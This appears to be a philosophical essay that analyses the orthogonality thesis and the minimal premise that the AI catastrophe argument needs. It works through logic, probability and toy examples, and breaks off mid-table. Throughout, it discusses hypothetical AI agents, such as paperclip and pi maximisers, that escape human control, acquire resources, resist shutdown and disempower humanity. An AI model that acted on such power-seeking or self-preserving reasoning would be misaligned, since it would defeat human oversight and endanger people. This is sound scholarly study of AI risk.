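# The minimal orthogonality premise required by the AI catastrophe argument

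## The catastrophe argument and what a minimal premise is

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, is roughly the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal, including a pointless or monstrous one. The thesis usually appears as part of a larger argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, perhaps extinction. Defenders of that argument often use the thesis as a premise, and critics often attack the argument by attacking the thesis. Which of these attacks and defences matter depends on how much of the thesis the argument needs.

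The catastrophe argument is older than the term "orthogonality thesis". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces the first half of the argument to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities and eventually take control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put the whole argument together in 2008 but left the thesis implicit. Bostrom made it explicit in 2012.

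### The argument in steps

In its usual form the argument runs like this:

1. Highly capable AI is a realistic prospect.
2. Such a system could escape human control.
3. Its goals need not be good.
4. Many goals give an agent reason to seek power, including power over humans.
5. So highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity.

Writers divide the catastrophe argument into different numbers of premises. Müller and Cannon (2021) use two in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six.

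The claims about capability and control concern what a system could do, whatever its goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) survey the debate in *Artificial Intelligence* and describe several ways AI might gain enough power to matter. A system might far exceed the smartest humans at tasks that bring power, such as developing weapons or playing the stock market. Huge numbers of copies of a capable program might cooperate, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand over power, as an army would if it let AI run its drones. None of this requires consciousness, or humanlike beliefs and desires. Superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually every domain, may not be necessary either. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks it plausible that superiority in a few strategically important domains would be enough to overpower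 humanity.

The claim that the system's goals need not be good depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Intelligence in this sense is an ability to find effective means to given ends, and the ends can be anything. A chess program that finds the winning move has some of this ability, whether or not winning at chess is worthwhile. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, would prefer "efficiency" because "intelligence" has too many other associations, and keeps "intelligence" only because it is so well established.

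An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else, as when someone buys a train ticket in order to travel. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Intelligence clearly affects instrumental goals, since means-ends reasoning is mostly a matter of working out which ones to adopt.

The standard example of a final goal gone wrong is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. This machine's only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. While it is weak, it makes paperclips. Once it is vastly more capable than its makers, it turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including human bodies. The machine bears no malice towards anyone, but it has a dangerous goal, which here means a final goal whose pursuit by a sufficiently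 capable agent would be catastrophic for humanity, whether or not the agent is hostile.

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi shows how the step about power works more clearly than the paperclip example, because making paperclips uses up material. Nothing in the pi goal refers to people or to the physical world beyond the calculation. But the agent could calculate more digits with more computers, it would need energy to run them, and it couldn't calculate any if it were switched off. So it has reason to acquire resources and to remove whatever might interfere with it, including humans. An agent that counts grains of sand has much the same reasons. This is an example of instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: preserving themselves, keeping their final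 goals intact, improving their own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

The catastrophe argument may apply even to agents with modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if nothing else it could do has a higher expected value.

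Instrumental convergence has limits. Bales and colleagues point out that resources are of little help to an agent whose goal is to do nothing, which is why careful statements of the idea are limited to a wide range of goals. Tarsney makes the idea precise. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a numerical score, and assumes that the function is chosen at random without favouring any outcome. Roughly, a means is convergent if an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is convergent in this sense, but that the claim may not predict very much, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without already knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute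 or nearly absolute power, like the agent in the catastrophe argument.

### Bostrom's thesis and an older slogan

Bostrom defines orthogonality by saying that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". This describes a graph with intelligence along one axis, final goals along the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point. He then restates this without the metaphor, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal".

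The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's definition allows for exceptions, and he gives examples. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. "In principle" restricts the claim to what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal. The definition also does not address which goals are common or which ones engineers are likely to produce.

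*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, a conference paper by Fox and Shulman (2010), had stated a weaker claim in its title two years earlier. It considers three ways greater intelligence might lead to better conduct. An intelligent agent might treat people well because doing so serves its own interests, because it has acquired a lasting disposition to be kind, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman judge each route either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless somebody designs the system for it. The blogger Lincoln Cannon heard Fox present the material and reported the reasoning about the first route in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010): self-interested good conduct depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and humans may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. Fox concluded that people should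 engineer benevolence into such systems and not wait for it to emerge. Cannon accepted this conclusion but doubted several of the arguments for it.

The slogan is much weaker than Bostrom's thesis. It is true if even one possible superintelligence lacks benevolence, so it would hold if ninety-nine in a hundred were benevolent, or if high intelligence were compatible with only two final goals, one kind and one cruel. Bostrom's thesis would be false in either case. But the slogan may be slightly too weak for the catastrophe argument. An agent that wants to do nothing at all is not benevolent, but it is not a threat either. The argument requires a goal that is both dangerous and compatible with great capability, and a lack of benevolence doesn't guarantee one.

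Several philosophers state the required premise in roughly the weak form, even when they then use Bostrom's version. Müller and Cannon, who think the catastrophe argument fails, say it appears to need the premise that a superintelligent AI is "not necessarily ethical", but they go on to examine the orthogonality thesis. Dung, who defends the thesis, takes the relevant assumption to be that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals. He remarks that the thesis "may be logically stronger" than this assumption and in any case entails it. Tarsney's gloss on the thesis is weaker than Bostrom's own wording. He takes it to mean that however good at reasoning training makes a system, that skill does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare. Dung can safely defend the stronger claim, since establishing it also establishes the weaker one, but a critic who refutes the stronger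 claim may not have refuted the weaker one.

### What makes a premise minimal

A minimal premise is the weakest claim that still yields the stated conclusion when the other premises are held fixed. The definition uses three ideas from elementary logic, which a train journey can illustrate.

A traveller has to be at the airport by noon. She can get there only by train, and she is free to board any train she likes. She concludes that she can make it. This conclusion could rest on the claim that every train this morning arrives by noon, or on the claim that at least one does. Given that some trains are running, the first claim is logically stronger, because it implies the second but not the reverse. Each claim is sufficient, because adding it to the facts about her situation guarantees that she can arrive on time. Only the second is also necessary, because she can't get there on time if no train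 arrives by noon. The second claim is therefore the minimal premise. The still weaker claim that trains are running today is necessary but not sufficient, since they might all arrive at three in the afternoon.

Which premise is minimal depends on the conclusion, so the definition mentions a stated conclusion. If the traveler wants to show that she will be on time whichever train she boards, she does need the claim about every train. Similarly, "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "AI will probably cause a catastrophe" are different conclusions, and there is no reason to expect one premise about goals to be minimal for both.

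The other premises have to stay fixed because how strong one premise must be depends on the others. If power were useful for hardly any final goals, the argument would need a system whose goal was destructive in itself, and an obsession with pi would not be enough. If people deliberately gave AI systems the goal of seeking power, as Bales and colleagues suggest might happen, the argument would not need instrumental convergence. Strengthening one premise while weakening another produces a different argument, and comparing the two reveals little about how much of the orthogonality thesis the original required.

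Logically, the weakest claim that completes any argument is the conditional "if the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion". This conditional is useless as a premise, because a person who grants the other premises but doubts the conclusion will doubt the conditional just as much. The minimal premise must therefore have some content of its own, which here means it must be a claim about the final goals that highly capable systems can or will have.

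### Why the minimum matters

Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that, taken literally, it is false. An agent whose final goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent that had them. He then offers an even weaker thesis, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals, and holds that it keeps nearly all the practical implications of the strong one. He seems right as far as the catastrophe argument goes. Maximising paperclips is a simple goal that does not refer to anyone's intelligence, so neither exclusion rules it out. A critic who gives the example of an agent that wants to be stupid therefore corrects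 Bostrom's wording without weakening the catastrophe argument.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading of the thesis, on which more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, from a weak reading, on which more or less any pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they refute only the strong reading, as the paper acknowledges. The catastrophe argument does not require the strong reading, since dangerous goals need not be possible everywhere. But the weak reading may not be enough, because a pairing that is possible only in some exotic environment does not threaten people in ours.

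The opposite mistake is to prove something too weak and treat the argument as complete. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds this mistake in the step about power. One claim called instrumental convergence is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and that the leading defences of that case do not establish it. He gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

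The distinction is sound, but the argument may not need quite as much as Thorstad asks for. He is challenging the claim that AI poses a significant existential risk, and it is reasonable to require a premise about a wide range of agents to support that claim. If the conclusion is only that AI could cause a catastrophe, it would be enough for one agent that pursues power without scruple to be possible.

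The orthogonality thesis can have the same gap. Bales and colleagues observe that safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, and that human intentions and training methods will probably constrain those goals. A complete proof that intelligence can go with almost any goal would leave open whether anyone will build a system with a dangerous one. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, reaches a similar view. He writes that it matters to AI designers mainly as a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals.

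The tests below first cover the wording of the premise, the conclusion each wording can support, and the objections that the weak wording is trivial or that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument. They then cover the extra premise that would make dangerous goals likely, the claims that capable agents converge on good goals (some of which appeal to objective moral truths), and whether an agent's goals last as it grows more capable. The final tests cover versions of the argument that never mention the orthogonality thesis.

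## Stating the premise for some goal or for almost any goal

The catastrophe argument could rest on either a narrow or a broad premise. The narrow one, the some-goal premise, is that there could be an agent that has a dangerous final goal and is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The broad one, the any-goal premise, is that for almost any final goal, there could be an agent that has that goal and is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

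Bostrom's thesis covers almost any goal, but people often use it where a claim about some goal would do. Müller and Cannon use it as a premise for the conclusion that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence, as one of them summarises it in the forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One such goal would be enough to support that conclusion.

### The two premises in symbols

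A little notation makes it easier to check what follows from what. Let C(x) mean that agent x is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, F(x, g) that g is x's final goal, D(g) that g is dangerous, and E(g) that g is one of the exceptions that "almost" allows. The symbol ◇ means "possibly", ∃ "there is at least one", ∀ "for every", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and → "if … then". The premises are then:

Some-goal premise: ◇∃x∃g (C(x) ∧ F(x, g) ∧ D(g))

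Any-goal premise: ∀g (¬E(g) → ◇∃x (C(x) ∧ F(x, g)))

In these formulas, an agent's final goal is everything it wants as an end in itself, so an agent that wants both paperclips and human welfare has one mixed goal. If each want counted as a separate goal, a benevolent agent that slightly valued paperclips would count as having the paperclip goal, and the any-goal premise could be true even if no dangerous agent were possible. The formulas also assume a fixed list of goals and a fixed classification of which ones are dangerous.

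The any-goal premise requires that each goal could be held by at least one possible agent, not by every kind of agent. Yudkowsky's article *Orthogonality Thesis*, in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design whose goals can only be functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. An engineer could not easily make AIXI-tl pursue the goal of creating diamonds, but this does not count against the premise if some other design could have that goal.

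The symbol ◇ can be read in more than one way. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" is ambiguous. It may mean only that an agent with a given combination of intelligence and goal exists mathematically, while some combinations are far more natural and likely than others. One could also read ◇ more narrowly, as "the laws of physics allow" or "human engineers could build". The logical relations below hold on each reading, as long as both premises use the same one.

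The some-goal premise is equivalent to denying that capability guarantees a goal that isn't dangerous. With □ for "necessarily", the denial is:

¬□∀x∀g ((C(x) ∧ F(x, g)) → ¬D(g))

Denying that a statement is necessary means claiming that it could be false. The statement after the box is false only if some agent is capable enough and has a dangerous goal, so denying its necessity means claiming that such an agent is possible. This is the some-goal premise. Anyone who rejects it therefore has to defend the claim that no possible agent, however designed, is both that capable and dangerous in its goals.

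Tarsney describes orthogonality as the claim that skill at reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. Taken strictly, this claim is weaker than the denial above, though the two sound alike. If every capable agent had to want either to help people or to do nothing, capability would not guarantee either goal, but no capable agent would be dangerous.

### From "not benevolent" to "dangerous"

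A goal can fall well short of benevolence without threatening anybody. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned by common definitions, since its goal is not quite what people would want, but nobody would expect it to end civilisation. He suggests two stronger conditions that would make misalignment matter. An agent might see far less wrong with disempowering humanity than it should, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss of human control. The paperclip maximiser meets both conditions because it sees nothing wrong with disempowering people.

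Writers who start from an AI's lack of benevolence usually rely on instrumental convergence to argue that it would be dangerous. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses orthogonality only to conclude that AIs "are not automatically nice". It then uses instrumental convergence to argue that an AI with no final concern for people would very probably try to take power from them and kill them all if it had the chance.

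This deduction doesn't work from a single example. Suppose nine in ten non-benevolent goals are dangerous, and at least one possible superintelligence is not benevolent. Its goal might be in the harmless tenth. One way to fix this is to name a goal that a capable agent could have, such as calculating pi, and show that this goal is dangerous. The other is to show that capable agents could have so many non-benevolent goals that they can't all be in the harmless tenth. The any-goal premise would do this if it has few enough exceptions.

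An agent can also want power without being dangerous. Tarsney describes each situation an agent might enter by the set of lotteries available there, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. He proves that if one situation widens that set in every direction, an agent with randomly chosen goals will prefer it with probability one. The proof applies to any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes, including benevolent ones. A machine that wants to cure the sick, for example, can also use free money and computers. An agent's danger depends on how much harm to people it would accept in exchange for power.

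*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about agents that resist shutdown. An existential catastrophe would greatly set back many final goals, so an agent's interest in preserving itself need not lead it to cause one. To predict that it would, one has to assume that the agent puts no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh the catastrophe. These are strong assumptions about a wide range of agents. But the some-goal premise requires only that one such agent be possible, and an agent that wants only digits of pi meets the assumptions by construction.

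Such an agent might still behave well for a long time. Bostrom allows that people could make promoting human welfare the pi agent's best way to calculate more digits. But the agent would try to destroy humanity as soon as it expected that doing so would yield more digits. Good behaviour under favourable conditions therefore doesn't show that a goal is safe.

### A world with five goals

The any-goal premise entails the some-goal premise if at least one dangerous goal is not among the exceptions. The proof is short:

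1. Let d be a dangerous goal that is not an exception.
2. By the any-goal premise, possibly there is an agent that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and has d as its final goal.
3. Since d is dangerous, possibly there is an agent that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and has a dangerous goal.

A toy example shows that the converse fails. Suppose there are only five possible final goals, and only the paperclip goal is dangerous. The table describes three possible cases, with "yes" marking each goal that a highly capable agent could have.

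| Final goal | Dangerous? | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promote human welfare | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follow people's considered instructions | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer questions truthfully | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Any-goal premise* | | True | False | True if "almost" allows one exception in five |
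| *Some-goal premise* | | True | True | False |

In World B, a critic of the any-goal premise is right about four goals out of five. But every highly capable agent in that world is a paperclip maximiser. The danger therefore remains even though the premise is false, and a safe highly capable agent is impossible.

People who doubt orthogonality sometimes have something like World B in mind. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news. It seemed to him that, if the thesis failed, human values were much more likely than paperclips to be ruled out as a goal. In one of his scenarios, systems that aim only to reproduce and expand their influence have a basic advantage over systems with any other goal. In another, powerful systems can pursue only goals about their own sensory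 inputs, because goals about the outside world take extra effort to maintain.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argues that selection among agents that compete and improve themselves favours goals that involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open. If all such agents end up with one goal, the post argues, it would probably be the growth of intelligence itself, but the post does not guarantee that this would be compatible with humans. Even if the argument is correct, it therefore does not remove the concern about catastrophe that the paperclip example illustrates.

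Armstrong uses "incompleteness" to mean that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have, and he notes that this is enough to contradict orthogonality. It does not contradict the some-goal premise, because the excluded goals might all be harmless.

World C shows why the proof needs the condition about exceptions. Capable agents can have four goals in five, which a generous reader might accept as "almost every goal", but the exception is the goal that matters to the argument. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, another LessWrong post, argues that the real world may be like this. If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, and if an agent cannot predict people well without grasping those truths, then morality would restrain the agents best placed to harm people. The exceptions behind Bostrom's "more or less" would then include the goals that hurt humans.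 The post concedes that an agent might be powerful enough not to need to predict what people would do.

The logical point is sound, whether or not moral truths could have this effect. The premise could hold for a large majority of goals without holding for any dangerous one, so the argument also has to show that at least one dangerous goal is included. Defenders of the catastrophe argument usually do this by giving an example, and if the example is convincing, they no longer need the claim about most goals.

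### Which level of intelligence matters

Bostrom's thesis generalises over all levels of intelligence as well as over goals. The catastrophe argument requires only the level at which an agent becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and both premises already include this condition as C(x).

The premise therefore doesn't need to cover low levels of intelligence. Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, but a system that simple couldn't overpower anyone. Armstrong instead sets low levels aside because one can always make an agent less intelligent, so the only claim that needs defending is that highly intelligent agents could have almost any goal.

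The premise may not need to cover the very highest levels of intelligence either. Even if all minds beyond some enormous level of intelligence turned out to be good, agents below that level but above the threshold for catastrophe could still be dangerous. Armstrong suggests that people who expect such a convergence should consider a society of closely linked AIs, each below the level at which goals converge. The society as a whole might be highly intelligent and have any goal at all.

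This makes a dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky less important to the argument. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in the orthogonality thesis for arbitrarily intelligent agents. Christiano thought this was far too high, partly because he took the claim to cover arbitrarily high efficiency, where a goal could slightly reduce an agent's efficiency in a way that never quite disappeared. An agent does not have to be as efficient as possible to cause a catastrophe, so the argument can proceed even if Christiano is right.

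How hard the premise is to defend depends on where the threshold lies. Armstrong treats human-level and superhuman AI separately, and he considers the thesis most vulnerable in the superhuman case. For human-level AI, he can argue that if any person has ever had a goal, however cruel or bizarre, engineers who could build such an AI could presumably build one with a similar goal, for instance by copying that person's brain in software. If huge numbers of human-level systems working together could cause a catastrophe, this argument comes close to establishing the some-goal premise by itself. If a catastrophe would take a mind far beyond the human level, the defender has to explain why such a mind could still have the same goals.

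### Why the broad premise needs "almost"

No careful writer claims that a capable agent could have literally any goal. Some goals undermine the intelligence of any agent that has them, and Bostrom's example is an urgent desire to be stupid. Armstrong adds a goal that changes whenever the agent's intelligence does. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement that it cannot prove, called its Gödel statement. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, and each improvement in its intelligence would then give it a new statement to prove.

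Other goals contradict themselves. Yudkowsky's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Even if aliens offered a fortune for this, nobody could do anything to earn it. Armstrong disagrees that such goals need to be exceptions, because an agent can have a goal it cannot achieve. He imagines an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic. It would soon work out that it had to show classical logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. The disagreement is about whether F(x, g) means that x has the goal g or that x is good at achieving it. Armstrong seems right if the question is only which goals an agent can have.

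A goal can also be consistent but intractable. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that makes a digital record of the quantum state of the universe, applies the function SHA-512 to it, and wants the result to be zero as often as possible. SHA-512 turns any digital data into a string of 512 bits, and the smallest change in the data changes the string unpredictably. Nobody knows a better way to get a string of zeros than trying one input after another, with odds of about one in 10^154 each time. As with the apples, no reward would help people work out what to do.

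An intractable goal is an exception because the agent could not be good at achieving it, but such a goal is not necessarily safe. An agent with great general ability and the SHA-512 goal might still collect every computer it could find to keep searching.

If there are infinitely many goals, then by a simple count almost all of them are too complex for any real agent to have, because only finitely many can be described in even a billion words. That would make the any-goal premise false. Its defenders avoid this by restricting the range of goals. Armstrong considers only goals of feasible complexity, and MIRI considers only "any compact goal". "Almost every goal" therefore has to mean almost every goal that is simple enough for a real agent to have.

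In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, Geraschenko worried about how far defenders of the orthogonality thesis might narrow what counts as a goal. They had told him that circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, don't count. He suspected that a better understanding of intelligence would rule out further goals in the same way. If "goal" simply meant whatever a powerful agent can want, the thesis would be true by definition. Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relies on the thesis would survive the exclusion of circular preferences, since both a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser should still be possible. This reply defends the some-goal premise well. It helps the any-goal premise less, because that premise is indefinite unless its exceptions are specified in advance.

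*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out a related shift in Armstrong's wording. He moves from the claim that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any goal to a supposedly weaker thesis about "extremely little constraint". If little constraint means that few goals are ruled out, the second thesis is roughly the any-goal premise again. If it means that intelligence barely affects which goals are likely, the thesis is a claim about probability that neither implies the any-goal premise nor follows from it.

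### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of orthogonality. The weak form is the claim that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some agent in the space of possible designs optimises for it. Paperclips are an example, and Yudkowsky would say the same of any other tractable goal. The weak form is therefore a version of the any-goal premise, with an exception for intractable goals, rather than the some-goal premise.

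The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself. To explain this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering to pay enormous sums for paperclips. People could then reason about how to make paperclips as well as they reason about anything else. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that did it for the money. The strong form would be false if the paperclip maximiser had to be a little stupid not to notice that its goal was pointless. The catastrophe argument does not need this addition as long as the handicap is not crippling, because an inefficient agent may still be above the threshold. A small handicap might matter little. Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that varies at random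 by about a factor of two, and a project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. The strong form matters more for predicting which systems will succeed, since a goal that severely handicapped its agent might disappear under competition.

A sceptic who grants that the space of possible minds is vast need only accept what Arbital calls an "ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis, which is too weak to support the catastrophe argument. That space presumably includes minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but those minds might be feeble, or limited in how intelligent they could become. If minds that want paperclips were like that, they would exist without threatening anyone. The some-goal premise rules this out by requiring the same agent to have both the dangerous goal and the capability.

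### What the broad premise is for

Even if one possible dangerous agent is enough for the catastrophe argument, Yudkowsky gives a practical reason for discussing the any-goal premise. He uses orthogonality to support two claims about policy, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that people can botch the attempt, in which case the AI will not automatically decide to be nice.

The claim that people can build a nice AI requires only that a capable agent could have one good goal. The catastrophe argument doesn't depend on this claim, and is strongest in World B, where the claim is false. The claim matters to people who want to prevent a catastrophe by making AI safe, since they would be wasting their time if no capable agent could have good goals.

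The claim about botched AI has two readings. It may mean that a botched AI could stay bad, so nobody should count on it to correct itself. This is close to the some-goal premise, with the added condition that a mistake could produce the dangerous goal. Or it may mean that no botched AI would ever correct itself. This second reading is a generalisation, but only about the systems that mistakes would produce, and it does not follow from the any-goal premise. Under that premise, at least one agent is possible for each goal, but another agent that starts with the same goal might later abandon it.

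Neither policy claim, then, requires the premise to hold for almost every goal. The any-goal premise is convenient because it covers both good and bad goals, so it supports both the hope of building a nice AI and the fear of failing. It also makes the argument less dependent on any one example. Someone who relies on the some-goal premise has to defend a particular dangerous goal. If a critic found a reason why no intelligent agent could want paperclips, a defender of the any-goal premise could switch to digits of pi or grains of sand.

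Both policy claims are about what people can build, and the existence of an agent somewhere in the space of possible designs does not show that people can build it. "Implementation dependence", a claim in the Arbital article's draft notes, fits them better. It is the claim that the methods of AI development within human reach are varied enough to yield both aligned and misaligned designs. The notes describe this as the core of the case that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible.

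Implementation dependence is less ambitious than "value loadability", the claim in the same notes that at least one feasible method would let its users give an advanced agent any goal they chose. Value loadability requires one method that works for every goal, whereas the any-goal premise allows a different design for each. Implementation dependence requires neither claim, because it would be true even if human methods could produce only two kinds of capable agent, one that promoted human welfare and one that made paperclips.

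Implementation dependence is both too strong and too weak as a premise for the catastrophe argument. It is too strong because it includes the possibility of an aligned design, which the argument does not need. The Arbital notes contrast it with "pragmatic inevitability", the claim that almost every feasible method produces an agent that behaves as if it were pursuing one particular goal. If that goal were dangerous and no feasible method avoided it, implementation dependence would be false, but the catastrophe argument would be stronger. Implementation dependence is too weak because a misaligned design might be no worse than the system that overvalues green tea.

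With both faults corrected, the premise is that methods within human reach can produce an agent with a dangerous goal and enough capability to cause a catastrophe. This is the some-goal premise with "possibly" restricted to what people could build. It excludes agents that exist only in exotic environments or as mathematical objects, but a separate premise is needed to show that anyone is likely to build a dangerous one.

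## Matching the premise to the strength of the conclusion

Two people can both say that AI threatens humanity when one means only that nothing rules out a catastrophe and the other means that a catastrophe will almost certainly happen. The catastrophe argument can have any of four conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

1. A catastrophe is possible.
2. A catastrophe is probable enough to justify precautions.
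3. A catastrophe is likely, meaning more probable than not.
4. A catastrophe is nearly certain, meaning at least 95% probable.

Given suitable premises about capability and control, the some-goal premise is enough to show that a catastrophe is possible. The other conclusions are about probability, so they need the likelihood premise, which is that the highly capable systems people actually build have a substantial chance of having dangerous goals. How large that chance must be depends on the conclusion. In the table, a premise is idle if the argument works just as well without it.

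| Conclusion | Premise about goals that suffices | Idle premises |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Some-goal premise | Any-goal premise, likelihood premise |
| Probable enough for precautions | Likelihood premise, with a chance that may be modest | Any-goal premise, some-goal premise |
| Likely | Likelihood premise, with a chance above 50% | Any-goal premise, some-goal premise |
| Nearly certain | Likelihood premise, with a chance of at least 95% | Any-goal premise, some-goal premise |

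The some-goal premise adds nothing in the lower rows because the likelihood premise already implies it. Anything that has a real chance of happening is possible. The some-goal premise still matters to critics, because proving that no capable agent can have a dangerous goal would defeat all four conclusions.

### From "could have a dangerous goal" to "poses a serious risk"

Müller and Cannon move from possibility to risk in a single sentence of their reconstruction. Nobody controls the superintelligent system they describe, and it could want almost anything, so they infer "a risk" that what it wants will bring it into conflict with people. Whether this follows depends on what "risk" means. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical meanings, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the probability of such an event, and its statistical expectation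 value, which is roughly the probability multiplied by the harm. The conclusion follows under the first meaning. But people who call a risk serious usually mean that its probability or expected harm is large, and the premises don't establish how large either is.

The five-goal example from the previous section shows that a serious risk does not follow from the mere possibility of a dangerous goal. In World A, a highly capable agent could have any of the five goals, including the dangerous one of maximising paperclips. Suppose that every developer in World A builds systems to answer questions truthfully, and that their methods never go wrong. A capable agent could still have a dangerous goal, but there is no serious risk that one will.

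A possibility claim is compatible with any probability, including zero. Something possible in principle may have no chance of happening in the actual circumstances, as in World A. Also, when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, one with zero probability can still occur. If a dart lands at random on a board, with no region favoured over another of the same size, the probability that it hits any given point is zero, yet it does hit one.

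In the forum discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one of the two philosophers offered a more formal version of the argument. Its main premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is existential risk from AI. The argument is valid, but only because this premise assumes the step in dispute.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses advocates of switching between weak and strong theses. It also holds that showing dangerous goals to be theoretically possible has virtually no bearing on how likely they are. This is right except for a reader who was certain that intelligence guarantees good goals. A convincing argument for possibility removes that reader's reason for assigning dangerous goals zero probability, but it doesn't establish what the probability is.

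Häggström closes the gap by defining a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. He allows that moral truths might turn every superintelligence away from bad goals, but he argues that since nobody can be certain of this, the probability of catastrophe stays above zero. This makes the conclusion very weak, because a probability of one in a trillion trillion would be enough to make it true. Häggström adds in a note that by "nonzero" he does not mean "very small". He puts the risk over the next hundred years near 10%, an estimate he defends at length in a separate book. That estimate could not have come from the orthogonality thesis, which would be equally true if the figure were 0.01%.

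Counting goals yields a probability of catastrophe only if we assume that goals are picked at random, an assumption the any-goal premise does not include. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* describes the argument that if we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, and only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human existence, then a superintelligence picked at random will almost certainly be incompatible with it. With the assumption of random selection, this argument would support even the conclusion that catastrophe is nearly certain.

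The probability obtained by counting goals also depends on how the goals are divided. In the five-goal world, giving each goal an equal chance makes the probability of a dangerous one 20%. Splitting the paperclip goal into sixteen, one for each of sixteen paperclip colours, raises the probability to 80% although nothing about the world has changed, because sixteen of the twenty goals are now dangerous.

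### The probability as a product

Writing the probability of catastrophe as a product shows where a premise about goals enters:

P(catastrophe) = P(K) × P(D | K) × P(S | K and D)

The vertical bar means "given". K is the event that people build at least one AI system that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and beyond their control. D is the event that at least one such system has a dangerous goal, and S is the event that such a system with a dangerous goal succeeds in causing a catastrophe. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it does not assume the three events are independent. It leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, such as a person using an obedient system to kill millions. Carlsmith's version of the argument multiplies estimates for its six premises in the same way.

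Suppose the first and last factors are both 0.5. The result then depends on the middle factor, the probability of dangerous goals:

| P(D \| K) | P(catastrophe) | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
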